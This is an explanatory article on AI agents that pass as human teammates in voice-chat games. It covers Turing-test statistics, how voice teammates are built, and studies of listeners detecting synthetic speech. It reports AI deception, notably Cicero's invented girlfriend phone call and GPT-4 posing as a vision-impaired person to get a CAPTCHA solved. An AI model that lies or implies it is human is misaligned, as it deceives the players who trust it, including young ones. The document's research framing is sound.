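# AI agents that pass as human players in games with voice chat, and the risks to trust and to young players

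## What is a synthetic player, and when does it count as indistinguishable from a person?

In an online multiplayer match, people play together from different places, and most have never met. A player picks a mode, such as teams of four, and the game's server groups them with others who picked it too. Players call this matchmaking. Many games also rate each player's skill and try to pair people of similar strength. Friends can queue as a party, which the server keeps together, while everyone else plays with whoever the server assigns. A squad is a small team that plays as a unit. Its members often coordinate over voice chat, which is live speech through the game or a separate app such as Discord.

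Strangers in a squad may play together for only one match. During that match, a player can usually judge a teammate only by their screen name, which can be anything, their voice if their microphone is on, and how their character moves and fights. For a long time, a teammate who talked was in practice a human, because computer-controlled players could not hold a conversation, but some now can.

A synthetic player is an AI agent that takes a place in a multiplayer game that a person could take. The simplest kind is a bot filling an empty place. A bot here means a computer-controlled opponent or teammate, usually silent, that runs on fairly simple rules or models. An agent that listens, talks and plays is far more capable. Computer-controlled players are not new. TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* (2026) describes fighting the Reaper Bot, an add-on for the shooter *Quake*, some 30 years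 ago. A non-player character (NPC) is a character that the game controls and normally presents openly as part of its world, such as a shopkeeper. The shopkeeper is not a synthetic player, because no player could have had that role. Usage is loose, however, and the chip maker NVIDIA also applies "NPC" to the allies and opponents that games add to make up for missing humans.

### Four cases

Whether a synthetic player misleads anyone depends more on who put it in the match and what they told the other players than on the technology.

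Some AI teammates are openly labelled as AI. KRAFTON, the publisher of the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, calls its talking teammate PUBG Ally a "co-playable character". Players meet it in a separate mode where, TechRadar reported, the opposing pairs also consist of one human and one AI. Everyone in such a match knows that each pair includes an AI, but a friend who overhears the conversation might mistake the agent for a person. If the agent joined its user in ordinary matches, other players might make the same mistake, because they may not see the label that its user sees.

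A publisher can also fill seats with unlabelled bots. The publisher then knows which players are artificial and could tell everyone at once, but the people in the match, on either side, cannot be sure. Most such bots do not talk, but no technical barrier prevents them from talking as an AI teammate does. In July 2026, the head of Krafton's AI game research told reporters that the company was developing Ally for uses ranging from filling empty seats to playing as well as a person, with the overall aim of creating a humanlike character (Kwak, 2026, *Krafton: "Users dislike AI bots that are too good"*, in Korean).

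An outsider can run an AI agent on an ordinary account. Only the operator knows, and the publisher may be as unaware as the players, so a label that relies on the publisher's records will miss the agent. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented example, in which a team at Meta anonymously entered Cicero, an AI agent that negotiates in text, in an online league for the board game *Diplomacy*. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, who learned it was an AI only when the research ended.

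In the remaining case, a person plays the game but speaks through a generated voice. That person is not a synthetic player, and listeners who take them for human are right. Listeners may still misjudge the speaker's age, sex or identity, or wrongly conclude that no person is there. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers limited evidence of how often people make that last mistake. Its listening test included dialogues that text-to-speech software read from scripts, some of them lightly edited transcripts of real conversations. Listeners took these for human less often than they did recordings of people, but more often than they did most AI systems that composed their own replies. Some teammates will therefore probably accuse a person who uses a generated voice of being a bot.

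### A comparison of two rates

Most research on whether people can tell an AI from a human descends from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In this test, a judge converses with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. The basic result is the judged-human rate, the share of trials in which judges take a speaker or player for a human. An AI is indistinguishable from people, for a given kind of judge, when its judged-human rate matches the rate for real humans under the same conditions. The conditions include the game, the time available, what the judges know and the AI's instructions.

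An example with invented numbers shows why an AI's pass rate has to be compared with the rate at which judges take real people for human. Suppose 200 judges each talk to one partner over voice chat, half of them to an AI agent and half to a person. The judges take 60 of the 100 AI agents for human, and 80 of the 100 people. A headline could accurately say that the AI fooled most of the judges who spoke to it. But the judges can still tell the two groups apart, because they accept people as human much more often. The margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 12 points with groups of this size, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck.

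Li and colleagues treat an acceptance rate above 50% as a sign that listeners cannot tell a system from a human. In their test, however, listeners accepted real people as human in 87% of English trials and 70% of Chinese ones. A system that scored 60% would have passed in both languages while trailing real people by 27 points in English and 10 in Chinese. None of the AI systems scored above 31%, so the choice of pass mark did not affect the verdict.

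Jones and Bergen (2023) point out in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that a 50% pass mark is weak, because judges who guess at random produce that rate and a partner who says nothing could reach it. In a game, that partner could be a teammate with the microphone off. Their stricter test is whether an AI is judged human as often as humans are. Their best version of the language model GPT-4 failed it, with a rate of 49.7% against 66% for humans. They add that this test may be unfair to the AI, which has to deceive while the humans need only be honest. That concern matters much less to a player who wants to know whether a teammate is real than it does in a contest between machines and people.

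The invented example also has a close real counterpart in a follow-up study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute text conversations and took actual humans for human in 67%. Despite the paper's title, the difference between these rates indicates that people could tell GPT-4 from a human, though not well.

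One half is the right benchmark in a different design, where the judge talks to a human and an AI side by side and must pick the human. If the two were alike, each would be picked half the time. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran that version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and judges picked the model GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. For practical purposes the AI more than passed, but strictly speaking it was not indistinguishable either. The judges noticed a difference and misinterpreted it, so one who reversed every choice would have been right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 achieved this result with a persona instruction, which told it to play a particular human character. Without one its rate fell to 36%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. A claim that a model "passes" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the instructions the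 model was given.

Failing to find a difference is also not enough to show that there is none. In the invented example, with ten speakers on each side and a result of six against eight, the margin of error would be nearly 40 points, so almost any AI would look indistinguishable. The better method is to decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible, then show that the real one is within that limit. *BEAGLE* (2026), which simulates students' work, did this with 852 judgements. People accepted 62.2% of the genuine work and 56.6% of the artificial work as real, and the difference fell narrowly within the project's limit. Tests of AI players could use the same procedure.

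Even a sound result of this kind shows only whether the judges could tell the difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, point out that judges may fail either because the AI's output really is the same as human output or because they miss the ways it differs. They gave people pairs of written answers about short stories, one by a human and one by GPT-5. People identified the human answer only slightly more often than chance, while a simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors separated the two kinds with about 92% accuracy. The result may not carry over from text to speech or play, but it does mean that software may still be able to spot an agent that no teammate can.

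### Two errors, and what the judge expects

A judge can mistake an AI for a human or a human for an AI. In the invented example, the judges mistook 60 of the 100 AI agents for humans and 20 of the 100 people for AIs. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) averages the share of humans and the share of machines that judges identify correctly into a single score, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect detection. In the example, the judges correctly identified 0.8 of the humans and 0.4 of the AI agents, so the score is 0.6.

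The score doesn't show how the errors would be distributed in a real match, where AI agents may be rare. Suppose 5 of 100 players are AI and someone judges all 100 with the same error rates. That person would catch 2 of the 5 agents and wrongly accuse 19 of the 95 humans, so 19 of the 21 accusations would be false.

A more suspicious judge mistakes fewer AI agents for humans and more humans for AI, without being any better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates this ability, called sensitivity, from suspicion. It measures sensitivity as d′ = z(h) − z(a), where h is the share of humans judged human, a is the share of AI agents judged human, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If h is 80% and a is 60%, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59. A more suspicious group of judges with the same sensitivity might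 accept only 50% of humans as human, and would then accept about 28% of the AI agents. The same AI would therefore pass the one-half mark with the first group and fall well below it with the second.

Judges' expectations can affect whether they take a partner for a person. Jones and Bergen excluded 2,104 of the 6,845 games in their 2023 test because the judge had met only AI in the previous three games, and feedback suggested that such judges had come to assume the next partner would also be AI.

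A player in an ordinary match is at the other extreme, busy with the game and not asked whether the other players are human. Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero passed as a human player. Their evidence is that no message during the 40 games showed suspicion, although one player voiced some in a chat afterwards. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real games with unsuspecting opponents, but it doesn't provide a judged-human rate. Players who never considered whether Cicero was human made no judgment, and others may have kept doubts to themselves.

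In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) later told players in advance that an AI was present and asked them to guess which opponents it controlled. By the end of the game, the players' average F-score was 0.81, and 0.77 for those meeting Cicero for the first time. (An F-score combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of AI players caught; 1 is perfect.) The researchers conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such agents may be present. That is plausible, but the score overstates how well players could detect it. Cicero held more than half of the seats, and in a game with three humans, someone who accused all six opponents would score 0.8. Some of the apparent detection may therefore be readiness to accuse. The two *Diplomacy* studies show that a warning changes what players say, but not how much it improves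 their judgement.

### Silence, implication and lies

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition is useful here because it applies whether or not the AI has beliefs or intentions of its own, and a player can be deceived either way. However, it covers acts that differ considerably in seriousness.

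The mildest way for an agent to pass as a person is through a failure to disclose. Players assume that another player is human, and nobody corrects them. This is roughly what happened in the *Diplomacy* league. The website had a general notice about AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that their particular game included an AI. Whoever runs the agent or the game is responsible for this failure.

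An agent goes further when it implies that it is human, by doing or saying something that makes sense only if it is a person, without addressing the question directly. Cicero once dropped out of a game for ten minutes because its servers had failed, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie. It was a lie about the phone call, but it only implied that Cicero was human, which was perhaps more effective than claiming so directly. Giving bots names in the style of real players also implies that they are human, to a lesser degree. Breathing sounds and "ums" in a synthetic voice are harder to classify, since they make speech more pleasant as well as more misleading.

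A synthetic player lies about what it is when it falsely claims to be human, most clearly when a teammate in voice chat sincerely asks "are you a bot?" and it says no. Park and colleagues recount a test in which GPT-4 needed help with one of the "I'm not a robot" puzzles that websites use to keep out software. It posed as a human with impaired vision to get a person to solve the puzzle.

Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top *Diplomacy* players deliberately deceive others without ever saying anything untrue, so truthful statements don't guarantee honesty. A developer's intentions don't guarantee it either. Meta set out to make Cicero "largely honest and helpful", but the agent still claimed to have a girlfriend.

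## How does an AI agent talk and play like a teammate?

Meta's Cicero typed its messages in a board game, where a reply could wait a little. An agent in a shooter has to understand a teammate talking over gunfire and answer in time to be useful. Krafton and Ubisoft, two publishers that have described such agents in some detail, both built them as a cascade, a chain of programs in which speech recognition turns the player's words into text, a language model writes a response, and speech synthesis reads it aloud.

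### One request, step by step

Suppose a player tells an AI teammate, "cover me, I'm going left".

Software first has to detect when the player has finished speaking. It usually waits for a stretch of silence, but people also pause in mid-sentence. If the wait is too short, the agent cuts in after "cover me" and misses which direction to cover, while too long a wait makes it seem slow. Games in which players hold down a key to talk avoid the problem, since releasing the key marks the end.

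Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. This is harder in a game than in dictation, because players use slang, clipped commands and the names of places on the map. Krafton's developers told NVIDIA that they prepared their AI teammate, PUBG Ally, by studying how *PUBG* players talk in English, Korean and Chinese.

To understand what the player wants, the agent needs information about the game as well as the text of the request. "Left" depends on which way the player is facing, and "cover" depends on where the enemies are. The game engine supplies this information as more text. PUBG Ally's language model can call small programs, known as tools, that report on Ally's condition, its teammate, nearby items or the fighting. One might return "You are armed with M416, 24/30 bullets in the magazine." Krafton trained the model to call its tools again each time instead of relying on earlier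 reports, which soon go out of date.

The language model receives the request and the situation as text. It produces a short reply, perhaps "got you, watching the ridge", and an instruction the game can carry out, such as moving to a wall and firing at a particular enemy. Speech synthesis turns the reply into audio, which the game plays. Ordinary game software does the running, aiming and shooting.

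Like a request, an event in the match can start this process by prompting Ally's language model, so Ally sometimes speaks first.

### Where the time goes

In everyday conversation, people typically leave a gap of only about 200 milliseconds between speakers. They can do this because they anticipate how a sentence will end and prepare their reply while still listening. A cascade that waits for silence starts preparing its reply only after the speaker has stopped.

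Ubisoft has given the clearest figures for response time in a game. Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026) reports that early versions of Teammates, Ubisoft's prototype shooter with AI squadmates, took more than three seconds to respond. Engineers later cut this to 1.5 seconds. The table shows how delays of that size could build up, using Ubisoft's approximate totals and illustrative figures for each stage.

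| Stage | Each stage waits for the one before (ms) | Stages overlap (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Making sure the player has finished | 500 | 500 |
| Completing the transcript | 300 | 100 |
| Reading the game state | 100 | 100 |
| Language model | 1,200 (whole reply) | 450 (first words) |
| Speech synthesis | 800 (whole reply) | 200 (first piece) |
| Network and playback | 200 | 150 |
| Total | 3,100 | 1,500 |

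Ubisoft's system saves time by starting each stage before the previous one has finished, which engineers call streaming. It passes each instruction to the game as soon as the language model has written it, so the character can start moving while the model is still writing. It also synthesises and plays speech in pieces. The team switched to faster models as well, and shortened the language model's input by 30%. The input had been more than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the model has to read all of it before producing its first word.

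Even 1.5 seconds is more than seven times the human gap of 200 milliseconds. The spoken reply may take longer still, because Computer Weekly describes the measured loop as ending when the character reacts, which could mean its first movement rather than its first word. Faster models alone would not make the agent reply as quickly as a person, because the half-second wait for silence in the example is already longer than 200 milliseconds. A talk key would remove most of that wait and bring the total down to about a second.

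A one-second delay in replying would probably stand out in a relaxed chat between matches, but it would be much less noticeable in a firefight, where human teammates also answer late or not at all.

Krafton reduced the delay by running everything on the player's own computer. When its developers tried language models hosted in the cloud, the combined delay from the network and the model often made replies too slow for squad chat. They chose a small model with 2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and compressed it to fit alongside the game on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. They also kept part of the model's input identical from turn to turn so that the computer could reuse earlier work. The developers said players in Krafton's tests valued the quick responses, but their interview with NVIDIA doesn't include a delay in milliseconds to compare with Ubisoft's.

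### Reflexes and plans

If a language model takes 1.5 seconds to respond, a game that updates 60 times a second goes through 90 updates in that time. An agent that consulted its model before every shot would lose most fights because it would react too late.

Krafton and Ubisoft therefore leave immediate actions to more traditional game software. In PUBG Ally, this is a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules that the game checks many times a second. One branch might make the character take cover if it is under fire near a wall, and another might make it shoot at a visible enemy. The language model interprets what the player wants and sets a goal, which the tree carries out. Krafton's developers compare the two parts to instinctive reactions and deliberate reasoning in people. Ubisoft's Xavier Manzanares described a similar split in GamesBeat's *Ubisoft’s ‘Teammates’ demo showcases the future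 of AI NPCs* (2025). Rules let the squadmates shoot, take cover and follow, and the language model accounts for things the rules don't cover, such as the player's wishes.

In the example, the behaviour tree may already have the agent firing at someone before speech recognition has finished processing "I'm going left". The instruction that follows changes where the agent stands and which enemy it shoots.

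The split can also lead to a mistake that human teammates rarely make. The agent might say it is covering the left while its rules send it to a wall on the right. Krafton says it spent much of its engineering effort deciding which part should handle each task, and its automated tests check that Ally's speech and actions agree.

The split between talking and playing means that a player can't infer much from a teammate's fast, accurate shooting about whether the voice comes from a person or an AI. It also means that a publisher could give an existing bot a voice without changing how it fights.

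### Three openly artificial teammates

PUBG Ally's public beta ran from 17 to 30 June 2026. Krafton made the task manageable by limiting Ally to one map, Sanhok, and one mode. The developers gave a large language model an exact account of the map, the items and Ally's abilities, then trained a smaller model on the large model's answers. They wanted the smaller model to learn the game's vocabulary and its own limits, including when to look something up.

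Between matches, Ally also remembers the player's name, preferred weapons, favourite landing spots, any personal details the player has mentioned, and their past matches together. One tester asked Ally to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and in later matches Ally found one without being asked. Krafton says such moments made players treat Ally as a lasting teammate. That is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of comments the company selected.

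Krafton refined Ally through large-scale tests with more than a thousand players. The company's published account includes no satisfaction scores, error rates or comparison with human teammates. Its research lead, Hyunseung Kim, was scheduled to speak on 10 November 2026 about evaluation with real players and the live release, but the abstract, *From NPCs to Teammates* (AI and Games Conference, 2026), contains no figures either.

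Ubisoft (2025) announced Teammates as a research project after a closed test with a few hundred players, and doesn't intend to release it. The player gives spoken orders to two squadmates, Sofia and Pablo, and can also talk to Jaspar, an assistant without a body. GamesBeat's reporter, whose travel Ubisoft paid for, played for more than an hour without hearing a line repeated. Sofia and Pablo followed orders to flank an enemy or hold a position, but refused some that would have put them in danger. The reporter wrote that they felt like human teammates in many ways.

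The characters also showed weaknesses during the same visit. Replies sometimes took a couple of seconds. Another visitor, the conference organiser Tommy Thompson, blamed heavy demand for Google's servers. When asked how to heal, Jaspar gave directions to health packs that did not exist. The characters knew only what developers had described for them in text, so they could miss things that any player could see. Jaspar, for instance, could not read graffiti on a wall. Questions about such details might expose an agent more reliably than small talk, at least until developers give agents a way to process images.

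F.A.C.U.L. ("FPS AI Companion who Understands Language") is a Tencent studio's AI teammate in the shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite*. According to Tencent's *Gamers Have a New Teammate* (2025), it can distinguish more than 17,000 kinds of object and follow orders such as taking cover behind a red truck. Tencent's comparison of it to "a seasoned human teammate" is only advertising, because the company gives no measured delay or success rate for spoken orders.

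All three are openly AI. PUBG Ally has its own labelled mode, and Tencent promotes F.A.C.U.L. as an AI companion. Sofia and Pablo are visibly robots, according to ISPR's *First-person report*. So none of the developers has tested whether players would mistake its agent for a person if they weren't told it was AI.

Someone who wanted to run an agent on an ordinary account could assemble its speech system from existing parts. Ubisoft's faster version combined speech recognition from NVIDIA, a language model from Google and a synthetic voice from ElevenLabs, all of which outside developers can also use. Getting the agent to play would be harder. A publisher's agent gets the game state directly from the engine, while an outsider's would have to work it out from the screen or extract it from the game's memory, as some cheating software does.

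### What the voice carries besides words

A player may say "nice shot" sincerely or to mock a teammate who missed from two metres, but the transcript is the same in both cases. A cascade that passes only text to its language model therefore loses the speaker's tone before the model generates a reply.

A speech-to-speech system takes in sound and produces sound, with no separate transcription step. It can in principle respond to tone of voice, and it may be faster because it has fewer stages. Many such systems still take turns, so they must decide when the other person has finished speaking.

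A full-duplex model listens while it speaks. Many times a second, it takes in a slice of sound and produces a slice of its own, which may be silence. It can therefore stop when someone interrupts, or say "yep" when a teammate says "cover me" and still hear them add "I'm going left". That would make the timing of a conversation far more natural. A game developer might still prefer a cascade, since the game engine needs precise instructions and text is easier to check than audio before a player hears the reply.

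A system with access to the sound may not use it. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial speech-to-speech systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and the Plus and Flash versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. In phone calls, each system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who said that everything was fine, a bank officer checking whether a customer had really authorised a transfer of $8,400, and a recruiter asking for volunteers for a food drive.

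The callers had synthetic voices, which matched their words in half the calls. In the other half, the person who claimed to be fine was crying, the bank customer sounded frightened and the volunteer sounded sarcastic. Each of the four systems handled each version five times, making 120 calls in all. In 119 of them, the system did what the words alone suggested. All four ended every call with the crying person and signed up the sarcastic volunteer every time. In the one exception, OpenAI's system did not approve a frightened customer's transfer.

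The researchers then asked the systems directly how the speaker sounded. Three of the four usually recognised the distress, fear or sarcasm. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus distinguished the emotional recordings from the neutral ones without error over 20 trials of each. The Flash version was unreliable, and labelled the sincere recording as sarcastic more often than it did the sarcastic one. Most of the systems could therefore detect how the speaker sounded, but this had almost no effect on what they did.

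The systems handled the bank calls better when told to pay attention to tone and not to act on the words alone if the tone suggested trouble. Gemini referred the frightened customer to a colleague in all five calls, GPT Realtime 2 and Qwen Plus in four, and Qwen Flash in two. The same instruction barely helped with the crying caller. The systems remarked on the distress more often but still hung up in 19 of 20 calls.

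The systems also had trouble judging age. When older adult voices read lines written for a small child, GPT Realtime 2 estimated a child's age in all 40 trials, despite instructions to judge by the voice. Gemini, the best of the four, gave an adult age in 19. The study did not test the opposite case, a child who talks like an adult, which matters more for protecting young players. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a voice agent will notice from sound alone that it is talking to a child.

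This small experiment tested each emotion with one pair of opening recordings, and only five people checked that the synthetic emotions were audible. They heard the intended emotion in all 15 judgements of the emotional clips, but also in 4 of 15 judgements of the neutral ones. None of the calls involved a game. Even so, the systems' choices were so consistent that they are unlikely to be due to chance. An AI teammate built on one of these systems would probably take a sarcastic "nice shot" as a compliment, and might give a frightened player who said "I'm fine" no more help than a calm one.

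### Activision's application to learn from voice chat

Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, has applied to patent a method of training game characters with players' voices. The US patent office published the application, number 2026/0355629 A1, on 12 November 2026 under the title "Methods and Systems for Applying Machine Learning to Generate Gameplay Audio". Matsumoto (2026) describes the application in detail in *Activision, Publisher of "CoD", Files Patent Application to Train AI on Voice Chat*, published in Japanese.

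The system would continuously monitor the game and the players' voice chat, and link events in the match to what players say or shout. It might link a kill to a cheer, or sudden gunfire to a scream. In one example, the system captures audio from ten seconds before an event to ten seconds after it. A neural network trained on many pairs of events and reactions could then generate a fitting reaction when a similar event happens to a computer-controlled character.

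The application describes collecting audio from separate voice apps, including Discord, TeamSpeak and Ventrilo, as well as from the game's own chat. Calls on these apps can include people who aren't playing, so the system could pick up the voices of people who never agreed to the game's terms.

According to Multiplayer.it's *I nemici IA di Call of Duty potrebbero imparare a provocare* (2026), an Italian report, the method is meant to learn how players express themselves, not to clone any individual's voice, and it covers enemies as well as allies. A filter would remove abuse and offensive content from the collected audio. It would not necessarily remove taunts, because in one of the application's examples the AI learns that some players become more competitive when a character provokes them.

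Two players could also hear different reactions to the same event. Matsumoto describes profiles that record a player's language, location and degree of involvement in the game. The system would use them to filter the generated audio for that player, and would update the filters as the player gained experience. In other examples from the application, a character might speak more loudly or softly depending on distance, or react differently when a player kicks a door in instead of opening it quietly. A whisper might make a player lean closer to the device.

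The application also mentions adjusting a large language model based on an analysis of players' spending and engagement. Matsumoto doesn't say what the adjustment would be for. It could allow modest personalisation, but it could also allow commercial manipulation, such as changing a character's voice to keep someone playing or paying.

Human players could receive generated voices too. The application lists players who don't use a microphone, players with disabilities and anyone else who wants one. Generated voices could let people who can't or would rather not speak take part more fully in a squad, but they would also make a voice much weaker evidence that a player is human. If silent humans and bots both shouted in generated voices when a grenade landed, their teammates couldn't use the shouts to tell them apart.

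Reacting is also easier than holding a conversation. A bot can shout in response to an explosion without transcribing speech or waiting for another speaker to finish, so it could avoid most of the delays in a cascade. A bot that only reacted might sound convincing until somebody asked it a question.

The basic idea is older than the 2026 filing. IPqwery's *Activision Publishing, Inc*, a listing of the company's patents and trademarks, includes an application with the same title from December 2023. eXputer quotes a passage from that application that also covers capturing players' "gestures and movements" to train characters. Activision already holds a patent from 2020 on bots whose profiles and style of play make them hard to tell from people, as Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent No. 10,668,381* explains. The new application deals with how a bot sounds. Together, it and the 2020 patent describe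 much of what an unlabelled synthetic player would need, although that doesn't show that Activision plans to combine them.

Some news reports called this filing a patent, but it is only an application, and companies often seek to protect ideas that they never use. Z0RN (2026), in the German news item *Activision Blizzard*, notes that the filing announces no feature for any coming game, and Matsumoto likewise found no named title or date. The application is evidence that a major publisher has thought through how to make artificial voices react like its players, but not that any voice now heard in *Call of Duty* came from such a system.

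## Can people tell an AI voice from a human one in conversation?

Attentive listeners can usually tell an AI voice from a human one, at least with the voice systems of 2025. The most direct evidence is the speech-to-speech Turing test by Li and colleagues, in which every AI system fell far short of real people. In written chat, though, judges have picked an AI over a real person as the human nearly three times out of four. A teammate in a game falls somewhere between these cases, speaking aloud but often only a few words at a time, over gunfire, to people who are busy playing.

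### Nine systems in recorded conversations

Li and colleagues recorded 28 people from 10 countries and regions in a studio as they held short conversations, typically of 20 to 60 seconds, with nine AI systems. For each topic, they used the same opening line with every system, such as a student telling a parent about a bad exam mark. Such systems tend to introduce themselves as AI assistants, so the researchers usually gave them a human role and told them not to mention that they were AI. In some conversations they also told the system to sound more human. They discarded any recording in which a system revealed that it was AI.

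The judges were 397 people who played the test as an online game, with points for correct answers and a public leaderboard. They heard five recordings per round and decided each time whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. Some of the recordings contained two people, on similar topics and at similar length. The 2,968 judgments produced these judged-human rates:

| Second speaker | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
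|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 (Moonshot AI) | 31 | 11 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 26 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 23 | – |
| Doubao Pro 1.5 (ByteDance) | 22 | 22 |
| Hunyuan TurboS (Tencent) | 20 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 19 | 13 |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 12 | 10 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 7 | 16 |
| Spark (iFLYTEK) | – | 14 |
| A person | 87 | 70 |

A dash means the researchers did not test the system in that language. The ranking of the systems means little, because each rate is based on nine recordings and roughly 60 judgments, which gives a margin of error of around 10 points. Even the highest-scoring system trailed real speakers by far more than that margin, with a gap of 56 points in English and 47 in Chinese.

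Familiarity with AI seems to help. The judges most familiar with it were right 79% of the time, against 64% for the least familiar. Younger judges did better than older ones, while gender and education made little difference. Li and colleagues suggest that AI voices may find such tests harder to pass as the public gets used to them, though that assumes listeners get better at detecting the voices faster than the voices improve.

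Several features of the test favoured the AI. The researchers evened out the pauses between speakers, so a slow system did not sound slow, and they matched the volume of the two voices. They also left out many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because most of the systems could not do the same. The systems still failed, and judges would probably have caught them more easily in unedited recordings.

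It is harder to say how well a player would have done. The judges' task was harder than a player's because they overheard a conversation and could not ask questions, but easier because they had nothing to do except listen. Some of the human recordings also came from existing speech collections rather than the studio, so judges may have picked up on differences in sound unrelated to whether the speaker was human.

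### What gave the systems away

To find out why the systems failed, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the recordings on 18 features, from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like). A score of 3 meant that the feature seemed neither machine-like nor human-like.

Seven of the features concern language: remembering what the other person said, following a line of thought, pronouncing words correctly, switching sensibly between languages, being vague ("probably"), using fillers such as "um", and implying things without stating them. Four concern delivery: rhythm, intonation, stress and sounds that are not words. Three come from having a body and a background: breathing and mouth noises, slight slurring or trembling, and a natural accent. Two concern personality: excessive agreement and a style that sounds written. The last two are emotion in the words and emotion in the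 voice.

The systems came close to people on memory, logic and pronunciation, but did worse on delivery. Their rhythm and pitch were too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely hesitated or breathed audibly. They were below human level at expressing emotion in words, and further below it in their voices.

The AI systems were also too agreeable. When someone mentions a plan to spend five days travelling around Korea, a system might reply, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!", where a friend might ask why only five days. In a game, a similarly agreeable teammate would praise every kill and apologise for every death.

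Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well systems scored on a separate test of reasoning about sound and how often listeners judged them human, but only four systems had both scores, too few to establish much. The results for the scripted text-to-speech dialogues are more informative. Those voices were also synthetic, but listeners judged them human in 26% to 38% of trials, depending on the software and language, which was more often than for most of the conversational systems. This suggests that the conversational systems were probably less convincing partly because their replies didn't suit the moment, and not only because of how their voices sounded.

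The feature ratings are weaker evidence than the rates at which speakers were judged human. Three experts reviewed the ratings knowing which speakers were machines, and changed 29% of them, by about two points on average. That knowledge may have pushed the scores for humans and machines further apart. The emotion in the wording was one of the features they revised most often. Still, the finding about tone is consistent with Bartelds and colleagues' observation that commercial voice systems ignored the distress in a caller's voice.

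### Systems released since then

Studies of newer voice systems have addressed somewhat different questions from that test. The closest is by Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*. They collected 200 conversations, averaging more than five minutes, in which a caller booked a flight for two people or changed a passenger's booking. They recorded each of the 40 tasks five times, once with a human agent and once each with systems from Google, OpenAI, Inworld and the maker of Grok. Raters then compared the recordings in pairs and chose the agent that sounded more human.

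About a quarter of the pairs ended in a tied vote. On the rest, an individual rater agreed with the others 86.7% of the time. Agreement would have been around half if all five agents had sounded equally human, so listeners could hear clear differences. But Züfle and colleagues do not report how often the human agent won, and some of the differences must have been between one AI system and another.

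A second source, Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), covers more systems. It presents an evaluation of more than 40 voice models by Hume, a company that sells voice testing. According to Hume, a system can sound like a different person as a conversation goes on, and many systems miss hesitation, lose track when people talk over each other and struggle with background noise. Hume benefits commercially if developers believe that ordinary benchmarks miss such faults, but independent researchers have found the same faults.

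Artificial Analysis (2026) pays participants to talk to voice agents and say which they prefer, and in August 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live led its ranking. Reviewers noticed that the preferred systems tended to respond quickly and sound natural. But someone may like an agent that is obviously artificial, so preference is a poor guide to whether anyone was fooled. Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* compares pairs of clips on which sounds more human and includes recordings of a real person, but most of its clips last no more than about 15 seconds and none include a conversation.

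No one knows how often a current voice system would pass as human with attentive listeners. The 2025 systems clearly did not pass, and the newer tests do not show that their successors do. The rates in Li and colleagues' table may no longer hold.

### Short clips

Listeners do worse with isolated clips than with conversations. Müller and Choong (2026, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game. Players could replay each clip as often as they liked before judging it real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players judged 64% of the real clips and 29% of the fakes to be real. The share was 39% for fakes from commercial services, which someone building a talking agent would be likely to use.

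Listeners in a similar 2021 experiment accepted 73% of real clips and 27% of fakes as genuine. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of genuine speech, not worse at hearing the signs of synthesis. But listeners also seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, since their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.21 in 2021 to 0.92 in 2026. If it had stayed at the 2021 level, listeners as suspicious as those in 2026 would have caught about 80% of the fakes instead of 71%. The comparison is rough because the later study used far more speech systems and at least some different real recordings.

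Practice with feedback helped a little. Accuracy was 67% in a player's first five rounds and 71% for people who had played more than 15. It stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Unlike Li and colleagues, Müller and Choong found no meaningful advantage for younger listeners.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) got a more dramatic result in *Can You Tell It's AI?* with clips of 10 to 15 seconds, closer to the length of an exchange in a match. They wrote the openings of four scam phone calls, including every "uh" and "um", and had synthetic voices and two American men read them in calm and urgent versions. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, fillers and emotion, which the synthetic voices also had.

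Bhatti and colleagues interpret this as showing that listeners couldn't tell the voices apart. But listeners who guessed would have been right about half the time. Those in the study may instead have heard a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because people sound stilted when they read someone else's "ums" aloud. The study used only two human speakers, so the result could also depend on their voices.

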